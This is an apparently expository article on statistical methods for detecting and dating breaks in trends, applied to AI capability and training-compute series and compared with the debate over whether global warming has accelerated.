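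Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj showed that the classic BIC, Yao's version and their own all find the right number of breaks given a large enough sample, but the choice of penalty matters a lot in short series. They simulated series of 120 observations with no break, in which each value depended partly on the one before, and allowed up to five breaks and segments as short as 5% of the sample. In one set of these simulations, the classic BIC both chose five breaks and missed the dependence between neighbouring values 40% of the time. The modified versions usually found the right model.

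Even the heavier BIC penalty, 2 ln n per break date, is lenient with only ten points. If a series has no break, normally distributed noise and one candidate date fixed in advance, BIC is lower for two separate lines than for one in 25% of cases with no penalty for the date, 13% with a penalty of ln n and 6% with 2 ln n. With 20 points, these rates fall to 9%, 3% and just under 1%. Searching over many dates raises all of them. Matching the strictness of the 10.9 threshold used above would require a penalty of nearly 5 ln n for the break date in the ten-point series. These penalties also come from models without a time trend among the explanatory variables, so they are a guide at best for trend lines. A lower BIC for a model with a break is a reason to take the break seriously in a short AI series, but the analyst should still simulate how often a series without a break would produce the same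 advantage.

### How precisely a break can be dated

The date of a break can be uncertain even when the break itself is clear. In the ten-point series, splitting the data after the fifth point or after the sixth fits almost equally well, and either split fits about eleven times better than a single line.

One way to build a confidence interval is to keep every date whose SSR is close enough to the minimum. The analyst subtracts the lowest SSR from the SSR at each date and divides by the estimated noise variance, here 0.508/6 = 0.085. For a single break with normal errors, the result at the true date falls below x with probability

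(1 − e^(−x/2))²

in large samples. Setting this to 0.95 gives a cut-off of 7.35.

| Split after point | Total SSR | Excess over the best, in units of noise variance | In the 95% set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.35 | 21.7 | No |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.37 | 10.2 | No |

The break could lie anywhere between the fourth point and the seventh, a span of 18 months. The best estimate is in the last of the three gaps, so the uncertainty is all on the earlier side. The seventh point is more than twice as high as the early line at that date, so moving it into the early segment makes the fit much worse. The sixth is near where the two lines cross and fits either of them, and the fifth is not far from the late line, so the break could also come before either of these points.

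More data far from the break would not help much in dating it. A model released years earlier sharpens the estimate of the old trend but provides little information about which side of the break a borderline model belongs to. In the standard theory, as Casini and Perron explain, the break's position as a fraction of the series becomes exact as the series lengthens, but its date remains uncertain by a number of observations that depends on the size of the break relative to the noise.

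Casini and Perron (2018), in *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Structural Change Models*, found that the distribution of the estimated break date is generally asymmetric unless the break is large. The asymmetry increases with the true break's distance from the middle of the sample. For small breaks, the distribution has three peaks, and the confidence set can consist of separate intervals. An estimate reported as "March 2024, plus or minus four months" can therefore be misleading even if the total width is right.

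No method of building intervals is best in all cases. When the break is small, intervals from the standard method, due to Bai, contain the true date less often than they should. A method by Elliott and Müller has the most accurate coverage, but its intervals can be very long, and with correlated errors they sometimes include the whole sample even when the break is large. Intervals based on the likelihood ratio, the approach in the table above, tend to be conservative. The approximation that usually justifies Bai's intervals is also poor for a change in the slope of a trend. Software can add errors too. In *Validating multiple structural change models*, Zeileis and Kleiber reproduced most of the results in Bai and Perron's 2003 article but not some of the intervals for break dates, apparently because of numerical problems in the original software.

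An uncertain break date matters less for forecasting than for attributing the break to a particular model or training method. The doubling time after the break is 3.2, 3.0 or 3.1 months for the three dates in the 95% set, so extending the late line from any of them gives nearly the same forecast. Attribution is harder because the candidate models and methods span 18 months.

### Joined lines with an unknown joint

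The Bai–Perron method lets the fitted lines jump at each break. According to Estima, a maker of econometrics software, it cannot fit a trend whose slope changes while its level stays continuous. The method adds up segment SSRs from a table, but if two lines have to meet, the best line for one segment depends on its neighbour, so a segment has no single SSR to look up.

Segmented regression uses the equation given earlier for joined lines, but treats the date τ of the joint as unknown. The equation's last term, d × max(0, t − τ), is called a hinge. If τ is known, ordinary least squares gives the intercept a, the slope b and the slope change d. The simplest way to find τ is therefore a grid search, which tries every month as the joint, fits the other three parameters each time and keeps the month with the lowest SSR. In the ten-point series, the SSR falls from 1.08 with the joint at the fifth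 point to 0.66 three months later and 0.53 at the sixth point, then rises to 0.80 three months after that and 1.41 at the seventh.

Vito Muggeo's method is faster and can handle several joints at once. Muggeo (2008) introduced *segmented*, a package for the statistical language R that implements it. The method starts from a guess for τ and adds a temporary term that lets the lines jump there. It then uses the fitted jump to work out how far to move the joint to close the gap. With one joint, each round amounts to fitting separate lines on either side of the current guess and moving the guess to where they cross.

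Suppose the analyst first splits the invented series just after the fourth point. The lines fitted separately to points 1–4 and 5–10 cross at 6.02, slightly after the sixth point. Splitting at 6.02 moves the crossing to 5.77, and splitting at 5.77 moves it to 5.96. Splitting at 5.96 gives 5.96 again, so the search ends there, about a week before the sixth point, with doubling times of 6.1 months before the joint and 3.0 months after it.

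The method can fail when the slope change is small. Two nearly parallel lines may cross far outside the data, and a small change in one point can move the crossing by years. The method can also stop at a joint that fits better than nearby ones but is not the best overall. Starting from several guesses, or checking the answer against a grid search, helps avoid this.

An approximate 95% interval for the joint runs from the fifth point to between four and five months after the sixth, about ten months in all. That is narrower than the 18 months for separate lines, but the extra precision comes from assuming that the series did not jump. If it did jump, the interval is too narrow and may be in the wrong place.

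The ordinary significance test for d is invalid when the same data were used to choose τ, just as a Chow test is invalid at a searched date. The CRAN description of the *segmented* package lists separate methods for testing whether a joint exists and for calculating its interval. Cancer statisticians, who use joined lines to describe trends in disease rates, often choose the number of joints with permutation tests. They shuffle the residuals of the simpler fit many times, repeat the whole search on each artificial series, and count how often chance alone improves the fit as much as adding joints did in the real series.

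### A probability for each date

Bayesian change-point models produce a probability for every possible break date. The analyst starts with prior probabilities for the number of breaks, their dates and the slopes, then updates them with the data. Kashiwagi's *Bayesian Detection of Structural Changes* gives such a method for an unknown number of breaks.

If the ten-point series has exactly one break, and the five admissible dates are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each date is proportional to SSR⁻³, with a small adjustment for segment lengths. This calculation uses flat priors on the lines and the usual vague prior on the noise. The probability of a break is 0.6% after the third point, 14% after the fourth, 36% after the fifth, 46% after the sixth and 3% after the seventh. A forecaster can make a projection from each date and weight it by these probabilities, without having to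 choose between two dates that fit about equally well.

These probabilities are conditional on a break having happened. Estimating the probability that one happened requires a prior probability of a break and a prior distribution for the size of the slope change. That distribution can't be flat over an unlimited range, because it would have no definite height and the result depends on that height. In a short series, the choice of prior can determine the result, so anyone reporting a probability of a break should show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

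### How much data these methods need

Most of the theory behind these methods describes what happens as a series becomes very long. Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj treated 120 observations as the small sample in their simulations, and at that length every method they tried often failed to identify the right model when there were two breaks. AI capability series are far shorter, typically 10 to 20 frontier models. For example, Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models uses 13. A fit with two breaks and a separate line for each segment estimates nine quantities (six line coefficients, two break dates and the noise level) from those 10 to 20 data points.

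The US National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Trends Progress Report* sets limits for series of about this length. It does not search for joints in series of 2 to 6 points. It allows at most one joint for 7 to 11 points, two for 12 to 16 and three for 17 to 21, with at least three points in every segment. These limits are probably generous for AI data, because national cancer rates summarise very large populations, while a single model's time horizon may be uncertain by a factor of four or more.

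A rough calculation shows how precisely we can date a break with 20 data points. Suppose 20 models appear at even intervals over three years, the doubling time falls from six months to three halfway through, and models typically land about 40% above or below the trend. If the fitted trend lines meet at the break, the 95% interval for its date is about 11 months wide. If the doubling time falls only to four and a half months, the same formula gives about 33 months, nearly the whole record, so the data may not give a useful date for a milder speed-up.

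Adding every minor release to the series improves the estimate of the break date less than one would expect from the larger number of observations. Casini and Perron found that the precision of the estimate depends more on the length of time the series covers than on the number of observations within it. Models released close together also tend to share methods and developers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

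From a series of 10 to 20 frontier models, an analyst can usually establish at most one break, and its date is best reported as a range.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A date proposed from outside the data | Chow test |
| One unknown date, and the level may have jumped | Sup-F search with a simulated threshold |
| One unknown date, and a jump is implausible | Segmented regression, checked with a grid search |
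| Several unknown dates in a long series | Bai–Perron, with a double maximum test first |
| Choice between a broken line and a smooth curve | BIC with a charge for each date, checked by simulation |
| A break is likely but several dates fit about equally well | Bayesian probabilities for the dates |
| Six points or fewer in total | No search for a break |

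## What creates a false break or hides a real one

Most of the thresholds given so far assume independent errors, but errors for frontier models probably aren't independent. A run of related models above the trend can look like a change in slope.

### Correlated errors and random walks

Even moderate correlation between errors makes a Chow test find false breaks too often, because the test assumes independent errors. If half of each error carries over to the next point, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% finds a break about 37% of the time in a long series that has none, even at a date fixed in advance. With that much carryover, the series contains only as much information about the trend as one with a third as many independent points. If 30% carries over, the false-positive rate is about 20%.

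In the extreme case, the whole error carries over. The series is then a random walk with drift:

next value of log₂ y = current value + drift + random shock.

A random walk has no trend line to return to, so each lucky jump raises all later values. Suppose the drift is two doublings a year and each quarter adds a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. A year's four shocks together have a standard deviation of one doubling, so growth falls outside the range of one to three doublings in about a third of years. The doubling time can appear to be twelve months in one year and four months in the next, even though the process hasn't changed.

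*Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that the estimated break date converges to the true one under very general conditions, but not for random walks, where a search can find a break near the middle of a series that has none. *A Note on Spurious Break* (Bai, 1998) proved this mathematically. Roughly, this happens because a straight line fits a short stretch of a random walk much better than a long one, and a split near the middle shortens both segments. Using BIC to choose the number of breaks does not prevent the error. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) showed that BIC selects too many breaks in a random walk that has none.

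A trend with a real break can also be mistaken for a random walk. Standard tests for a random walk compare it with fluctuations around a single unbroken line. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series fluctuates around a line with one break, these tests cannot reject the random walk, however long the series is. Perron then allowed for a level shift at the crash of 1929 and rejected the random walk for 11 of 14 economic series. That result depends on treating 1929 as a date known from outside the data. Christiano's simulations called this kind of assumption into question.

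A simple check is to test the growth between consecutive points instead of the points, because the increments of a random walk are independent even though its levels are not. In the invented ten-point series from the previous two sections, growth averages 0.94 doublings per half-year up to the sixth point and 1.98 after it. A test for a change in this average gives an F of 10.2, which exceeds the threshold of 5.59 for a break date fixed in advance but not the threshold of 12.2 for a date found by searching over five candidates. The evidence for a break, which was overwhelming when errors were assumed independent, is therefore only suggestive if the series is a random walk.

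If the errors are independent, testing increments wastes information and may miss a real break. Casini and Perron describe tests for a slope change that are valid in both cases. One of them takes a weighted average of the statistics suited to each case. These tests rely on large samples, so with 10 to 20 models it is more practical to run the analysis both ways and report both results.

### Testing again after every release

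Forecasters tend to refit AI trends whenever a notable model appears, and each refit is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. In the simplest case, if an analyst tests whether an average differs from zero after each equal batch of data, using the ordinary 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The sup-F test corrects for searching for the best break date within each refit, but not for repeating the test as new data arrive.

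Vera-Valdés measured the effect in monthly temperature data, after allowing for El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific) and solar variation. The first test for acceleration covered 1970 to 1990, and each later test added a month, up to the end of 2025. Vera-Valdés set a single threshold for all 432 tests using a bootstrap of the largest statistic among them. The bootstrap randomly flipped the signs of the residuals in ten-month blocks, which preserved the correlation between neighbouring months.

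Acceleration passed the ordinary significance threshold in March 2016 in NASA's record, May 2017 in NOAA's and December 2017 in the European ERA5 record. It passed the corrected threshold in September 2023, July 2023 and July 2024, respectively. In two other records, HadCRUT and Berkeley Earth, it passed the ordinary threshold but never the corrected one.

The correction raises the threshold for significance, which also delays the detection of real changes. If warming did speed up in 2013 or 2014, as some researchers argue, the corrected test took about a decade to detect it. The date when a test first becomes significant is therefore a poor estimate of when the change began.

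### How little a short segment reveals

A real break can also go unnoticed because too few models have appeared since. Suppose an analyst knows the old slope exactly and fits a separate line to n new points, evenly spaced Δ years apart, with independent errors whose standard deviation is σ doublings. The standard error of the new slope is

(σ/Δ) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

For large n, this shrinks roughly in proportion to n^1.5.

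The table uses quarterly data points and noise of 0.5 doublings, about what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies. The true doubling time falls from seven months to four, which raises the growth rate by 1.3 doublings a year. The last two columns assume a two-sided test at the 5% level with a known noise level.

| New points | Time spanned | Standard error (doublings a year) | Chance of detecting a fall from 7 to 4 months | New doubling time detectable 80% of the time |
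|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 1.41 | 15% | 2.1 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 0.89 | 30% | 2.8 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 0.48 | 77% | 3.9 months |
| 8 | 21 months | 0.31 | 99% | 4.7 months |
| 12 | 33 months | 0.17 | Over 99.9% | 5.5 months |

The speed-up is effectively invisible with three data points but clear with twelve. Failing to find a break in the first six months after a suspected change is therefore almost no evidence against one.

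A significant result from three points is also misleading, because the estimated slope has to rise by at least 2.8 doublings a year to pass the test, more than twice the true change. The analyst would report a doubling time of 2.7 months or less when the true one is four months.

Waiting longer helps more than measuring more often, as it does when dating a break. Measuring twelve points instead of three over the same six months would reduce the standard error only from 1.41 to 0.92.

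An analyst can detect the change more often by assuming that the series did not jump. If the new line must start from the old one a quarter before the first new point, the standard error with three points falls to 0.53 and the chance of detecting the change rises to about 67%. But then any one-off gain counts as faster growth.

Estimates of recent time horizons are noisier than assumed in the table. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If all of that error were independent between models, the chance of detecting the speed-up with six data points would fall from 77% to about 30%.

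### Which models to include

Forecasters usually fit trends only to frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model. This rule favours models with lucky scores. Once an overestimated model holds the record, later models have to beat its inflated score to enter the data, so genuine improvements can be left out for months.

The frontier also depends on how many models developers release. Suppose the scores of models from the same quarter are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. On average, the best of five is 1.7 doublings above the mean, and the best of twenty is 2.8 above it. If releases rise from five a quarter to twenty over one year, and the average model improves by two doublings in that time, the frontier gains about three. The doubling time appears to fall from six months to four. The higher frontier is real, but the extra growth ends when the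 number of releases stops rising, so extending the four-month trend past that point would overstate progress.

Fitting the trend to all models avoids this problem. But if developers begin to release many small, cheap models, the average score falls even while the best models improve as fast as before.

Release timing can also create or hide a break. Least squares weights every model equally, so a quarter with five minor updates counts five times as much as a quarter with one release. If a developer holds back a finished model for three months, its point moves three months to the right, which is half a doubling on a trend that doubles every six months. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the vertical axis is a model's rank among all models so far. A developer that reaches a new level in one large release raises the top rank by one, while reaching the same level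 through 100 small releases raises it by 100.

Epoch AI checked for such effects by preparing its data in four ways: record-setters only, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best available score on each day, and a daily series that interpolates between records. Interpolation keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four rules. But a daily series contains only as much evidence as the models behind it, so treating hundreds of daily values as independent points makes the standard errors far too small.

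Early scores need separate checking because there are few of them and they strongly affect the slope. Suppose five half-yearly models define the old trend and the true doubling time is six months throughout. If the first model's score is one doubling too high, the old trend's doubling time appears to be 7.5 months, and correctly measured later models make progress seem to have sped up. Lewis quotes an example from the paper behind the ECI, in which the estimated gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Many people had the opposite impression, and sparse data on the earlier models was one explanation suggested in the paper.

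### The vertical scale

Changing the scale can create or remove a bend in the same scores. Suppose a developer's models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark at half-year intervals. In percentage points, the gains shrink from 23 to 15 to 7. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the scores are equally spaced, so progress is steady.

If a test converts a capability c into a measured score f(c), then

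growth of the score = f′(c) × growth of c,

where f′(c) is the number of points the score gains per unit of capability at that level. The measured slope can change because capability grows faster or because models have reached a part of the test where each gain in capability earns more points. The scores alone cannot separate the two.

Lewis argues that nobody knows f for AI capability. To say that progress sped up, a forecaster needs an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Existing measures usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The ECI gets its intervals by fitting a logistic curve to every benchmark, but other curves fit about as well. In a comparison that Lewis cites, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and a clipped straight line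 explained 86.8%. If the shape of the curve can differ between benchmarks, the scores determine only the order of the models.

Lewis doubts that time horizons measure capability in equal steps, even though they have a natural unit and a true zero. The logarithm of the horizon is roughly proportional to the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in that share. In the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, that one update would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

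Lewis then suggests that the apparent speed-up in 2024 came from a change in the kind of task being measured. Roughly the shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. A project requires many actions to succeed in sequence, so small differences in reliability have a larger effect. If a model's success rate per action rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore produce a steeper slope once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and the bend in METR's data occurs at about that point. The ECI may have a similar problem, because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared in 2024, when reasoning models did. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

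Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", since sharper benchmarks are also compatible with a real speed-up that the ECI measures correctly. The best reply is that forecasters may not need an interval scale of capability. Someone predicting when time horizons will reach 100 hours only needs the relationship between dates and measured horizons to persist. Even if Lewis is right about what caused the bend, the slope since then may be a better guide to that date, because future models will also be attempting long tasks. Lewis accepts this kind of extrapolation but points out that it doesn't show what a 100-hour horizon would mean for the world.

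The seam hypothesis is also testable. If the test causes the bend, models should start to improve faster when they reach a certain score, whatever the date, so developers a year behind the frontier should show the same bend about a year later. If a new training method causes it, the bend should appear when developers adopt the method, whatever their scores. Both explanations predict the same timing when developers who are behind also adopt the method late, so the most useful cases are models that passed that score without the method.

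This reply works for forecasts of a particular measure, but not for the broader claim that AI capability sped up. A bend that persists on several reasonable scales supports that claim only if the measures do not share a distortion, and the ECI and time horizons may share one. Physical quantities such as training compute do not have this problem, because one FLOP is the same amount of computation in any year.

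### A better-measured example: has global warming sped up?

Climate scientists disagreed about a recent break in warming even though they have long temperature records, an agreed unit and several independent datasets. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four records up to 2023. When they required the fitted lines to meet, they found only one break in each record, around 1970. When they ignored the correlation between neighbouring years, the search produced extra breaks, including a speed-up in 2012.

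Warming could have accelerated recently without the tests detecting a break. In the HadCRUT record, the best candidate for a break since 1970 was a rise after 2012 from 0.19°C to 0.29°C a decade, an increase of 53%. The rate would have had to more than double for the change to be statistically significant. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable increase for different starting dates.

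| Start of the faster warming | Smallest increase detectable with data to 2024 | With data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 55% |
| 2008 | 75% | 39% |
| 2010 | 84% | 39% |
| 2015 | 133% | – |

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, repeated the search with 2024 included and still found no break that reached 95% confidence. They then estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation from separate measurements and subtracted those effects. In the adjusted data, all five records had a break in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence. Without 2023 and 2024, only the breaks in NASA's and NOAA's records still reached 95%.

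Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, objected that Foster and Rahmstorf had left some correlation between monthly errors, which could have created a false break. Triacca and Pasini applied a sup-F test with a more flexible noise model to the same adjusted data and found breaks at nearly the same dates, all significant at the 1% level. In the unadjusted data, only NOAA's record had a break significant at the 5% level.

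So adjusting for natural variability matters more than the choice of test. Vera-Valdés similarly found that, without the El Niño and solar controls, no test for a simple form of acceleration was significant in any window after correction for repeated testing. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that Foster and Rahmstorf's tests treat the adjusted data as exact, even though removing natural variability introduces errors. That probably makes their confidence levels too high.

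The evidence that warming has sped up is also stronger than the evidence for how much. Foster and Rahmstorf's broken line gives a current warming rate of 0.34°C to 0.42°C a decade, while their quadratic curve gives 0.25°C to 0.29°C. Both models reject a constant rate, but they lead to quite different forecasts. In *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026), Beaulieu told Carbon Brief that the agreement across datasets was reassuring but that the acceleration might be temporary.

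An average may also hide changes in its parts. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) fitted a model to shorter and shorter records and found that acceleration became detectable earlier in some regions, particularly at high latitudes, than in the global mean. An index that combines many AI benchmarks could hide a break in only one field, such as mathematics.

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the El Niño index that would let them subtract most of the noise. They can reduce it by running every model on the same tasks, with the same tools and more attempts, but this doesn't remove the noise from irregular releases and differences between developers.

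### A checklist for a claimed break

1. Drop each point in turn and refit. In the ten-point series, with the break fixed after the sixth point, the later doubling time stays between 2.9 and 3.2 months whichever of the last four points is missing. Epoch AI also drops blocks of consecutive points from its daily series, because removing one day changes almost nothing. If a break depends on a single model, check that model's score before interpreting the break.

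2. Resample the scores within their margins of error and repeat the whole search each time. METR's horizons share many tasks, so their errors are related. It is better to redraw the tasks and recalculate every horizon together than to vary each model separately. Report how often the break survives and how widely its date and slopes vary.

3. Simulate series without a break, as in the bootstrap for the sup-F test, but include correlated errors and a random walk with drift. Copy any earlier rounds of testing as well as the search for a date.

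4. Change the vertical scale. Refit time horizons using the share of tasks completed, and refit benchmark results on both the percentage and the logistic scale. A bend that appears on only one scale is weak evidence of faster progress, although it may still matter for forecasting that measure.

5. Change the selection rule. Compare record-setters with main numbered releases and with an interpolated daily series, move the starting date, and leave out the least certain early scores. If the task suite changed during the record, refit using only tasks common to both versions.

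6. Refit as of past dates. Use only the models available at each date, predict what came next, and compare the broken trend's errors with those of a single line and a smooth curve. Epoch AI does this with an expanding window and judges each curve mainly by its errors over the following six months. In the ten-point series, the estimated doubling time after the break would have been 4.0 months with eight points, 2.9 with nine and 3.1 with ten. An analyst who had extended the first estimate by two years would have predicted six doublings, against nearly eight on the latest one.

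## Dating the eras of AI training compute

Estimates of training compute go back to the 1950s, and researchers have divided its history into eras several times since 2018. They agree that growth sped up around 2010, but disagree about how much it sped up and whether the trend changed again after 2015.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

*AI and Compute* (also called *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*), a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the compute used for well-known results that were compute-intensive for their time. The results ranged from AlexNet, the image classifier that popularised deep learning in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Compute grew 300,000-fold between them, doubling every 3.4 months. AI Impacts quotes the original text as giving a doubling time of 3.5 months.

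The first and last systems alone imply almost the same rate. They are 61 months apart, and a 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero therefore strongly influenced the result.

Amodei and Hernandez also named four eras, but these were stages in how people trained models. GPUs (graphics chips) were rarely used before 2012. Most results used one to eight of them from 2012 to 2014 and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. After that came specialised chips and methods that could use many more chips at once. A 2019 addendum introduced the division into two trends, adding older results and finding that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. OpenAI located the break between the trends by looking at the chart. It aimed for compute estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three for the newer systems, but only within a factor of ten for the older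 ones.

The fast trend soon stopped fitting the data. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of its 2012 predecessor, only one doubling more than AlphaGo Zero in 2017. They concluded that the earlier growth rate could not last long.

### Three eras from 123 models

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. By their count, the 2018 analysis had used 15. A milestone model had to advance the state of the art and be highly cited, historically important or in notable use. The selection was subjective for models from 2020 onwards, because they had little time to gather citations.

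They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute in each period. To get intervals, they resampled the models 1,000 times and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for.

| Period | Models included | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
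| 1952–2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 (16.2–31.3) | 0.77 |
| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) | 0.70 |
| 2010–2016 | All | 20 | 5.3 (3.9–8.5) | 0.55 |
| 2016–2022 | All | 79 | 6.7 (4.9–10.0) | 0.33 |
| 2016–2022 | Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 (4.4–7.9) | 0.48 |
| 2016–2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 (7.9–25.6) | 0.66 |

"All" excludes a few models with unusually low compute. The number of models varies slightly between fits. For example, the paper's headline fit for the large-scale group uses 16 models from September 2015 onwards and gives a doubling time of 9.9 months, with an interval from 7.7 to 17.1.

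Sevilla and colleagues used these fits to define three eras: a Pre Deep Learning Era up to 2010, a Deep Learning Era after 2010, and a Large-Scale Era from late 2015, when companies began to train models far bigger than the rest.

### How they chose the dates

Both dates are based on inspection of the chart and on the history of the field. The paper contains no formal test for a break, such as a Chow test or a Bai–Perron search.

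The usual date for the start of deep learning is 2012, the year of AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because most of what made AlexNet notable already existed. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and speech recognition researchers came to accept deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. The compute data showed no visible jump in either year, so it did not help in choosing between them.

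Starting the later era in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly affects the fitted trends, because only seven models lie between the two dates. The later doubling time changes from 5.6 to 5.7 months, and the earlier one from 21.3 to 19.6 months. The small effect makes the growth rates more trustworthy, but it also means that the data provide little evidence for choosing between the dates.

The break itself is clear. The two doubling times correspond to 0.56 and 2.14 doublings a year, and the published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.12. The difference is more than ten standard errors, well above the thresholds that apply when the break date is chosen by searching the data. If correlation between models doubled both standard errors, the difference would still be about five standard errors.

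A formal search might place the break earlier than either 2010 or 2012. When extended, the lines fitted before and after 2010 cross in 2008 or 2009, depending on whether the later line includes the large-scale models. Segmented regression would probably put the break near those years. The margin of error would be several years, because the old trend is based on 19 models spread over 58 years.

### The large-scale era is a second group of models

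According to Sevilla and colleagues, the old trend continued past late 2015 rather than breaking. Training compute for regular-scale models doubled every 5.9 months after 2016, compared with every 5.3 months for all models before then, and the later trend line starts where the earlier one ends, at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Large-scale models form a separate, higher line that starts with AlphaGo.

Pooling the two groups shows no significant change in slope. The doubling time lengthens from 5.3 to 6.7 months, but the intervals overlap almost completely. However, the pooled line starts about three times higher than the earlier line ended, so an analyst who ignored the grouping might report a level shift in 2016.

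A model from 2016 or later counts as large-scale if its Z-score is above 0.76. The Z-score is how many standard deviations the model's log compute is above the average for models published within two years of it. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a threshold that reproduced their choice. They acknowledge this and list 13 systems that could reasonably be classed either way, including Megatron-LM, GShard, Switch and DALL-E.

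Critics objected soon after the paper appeared. One argued that the group looked like a few of the most compute-intensive models from each year, relabeled, and asked why it excluded Turing-NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch. In response, the researchers tried other thresholds.

| Z-score threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time in months (95% interval) | Regular-scale models | Their doubling time in months (95% interval) |
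|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6–21.9) | 63 | 6.0 (4.6–8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8–19.5) | 57 | 6.0 (4.6–8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3–22.1) | 51 | 6.7 (4.9–9.9) |

The slopes barely depend on the threshold, but this does not show that the large-scale models are a separate population. In any normal distribution, about 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. That would be 19 of the 83 models, and the rule selected 20, so the large-scale group is about as big as one would expect from a single population. A gap in the distribution, with few models between the clusters, would be better evidence for two populations, but the long list of borderline cases suggests that there wasn't much of a gap.

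The difference in slope is stronger evidence that the large-scale models are a separate group. If they were the top of a single distribution with constant spread, their compute should grow as fast as that of the other models, but it seems to grow more slowly. The large-scale trend line is about 1,300 times higher than the regular one at the start of 2016, but only 30 times higher by early 2022. At those rates the lines would meet around 2027, so the separate group would be temporary even if the fitted trends are right.

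Much of the slower growth comes from two Go systems that appear early in the large-scale group and flatten its slope. Another critic pointed out that AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model, and that AlphaGo Zero then used twice as much as Master and remained the largest in the dataset until August 2021. Jaime Sevilla, the paper's lead author, was sympathetic to treating both systems as off-trend. In the paper's separate fit to record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, excluding them shortens the doubling time from 8.5 months to 7.5 and raises R² from 0.66 to 0.93. The compute of record-setting models from 2009 to 2016 doubled every 7.2 months, so there is little sign of a slowdown without the two Go systems.

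Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that companies suddenly became willing to pay for flagship projects, citing rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for the video-game system AlphaStar and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3. That may be true, but a large jump in spending on a few projects does not establish a lasting second trend.

### Why 3.4 months became about six

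Sevilla and colleagues used a dataset roughly ten times the size of the old one to refit the trend over the original period, from AlexNet to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017. Their estimate was close to the old one, which suggests that the old estimate was not bad simply because it was based on 15 models.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 – December 2017 | 3.7 months (31 models) | 4.5 months (24) | 3.0 months (7) |
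| December 2017 – February 2022 | 4.5 months (62 models) | 4.2 months (47) | 8.7 months (15) |
| September 2012 – February 2022 | 5.7 months (93 models) | 5.7 months (72) | 10.7 months (19), from September 2015 |

Including twice as many models from the same period raised the estimated doubling time only from 3.4 months to 3.7. Most of the models added to the dataset were from other years, and extending the period to include them changed the estimate more.

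The paper offers two readings: a single trend may have slowed after 2017, or the 2018 analysis may have mixed regular-scale and large-scale models just as the large-scale ones appeared. It favors the second, because the single fast trend did not continue after 2017 and the largest projects had a new level of funding.

In the table, the trend over the whole period is slower than the trend in either half, which neither reading explains. This can happen because separately fitted lines need not meet. For all models, the early line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017 and the late one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. The drop appears because the Go systems raised the end of the early line, not because developers cut their training runs. A large gap between separately fitted lines makes their slopes suspect, as in the debate over the supposed pause in global warming.

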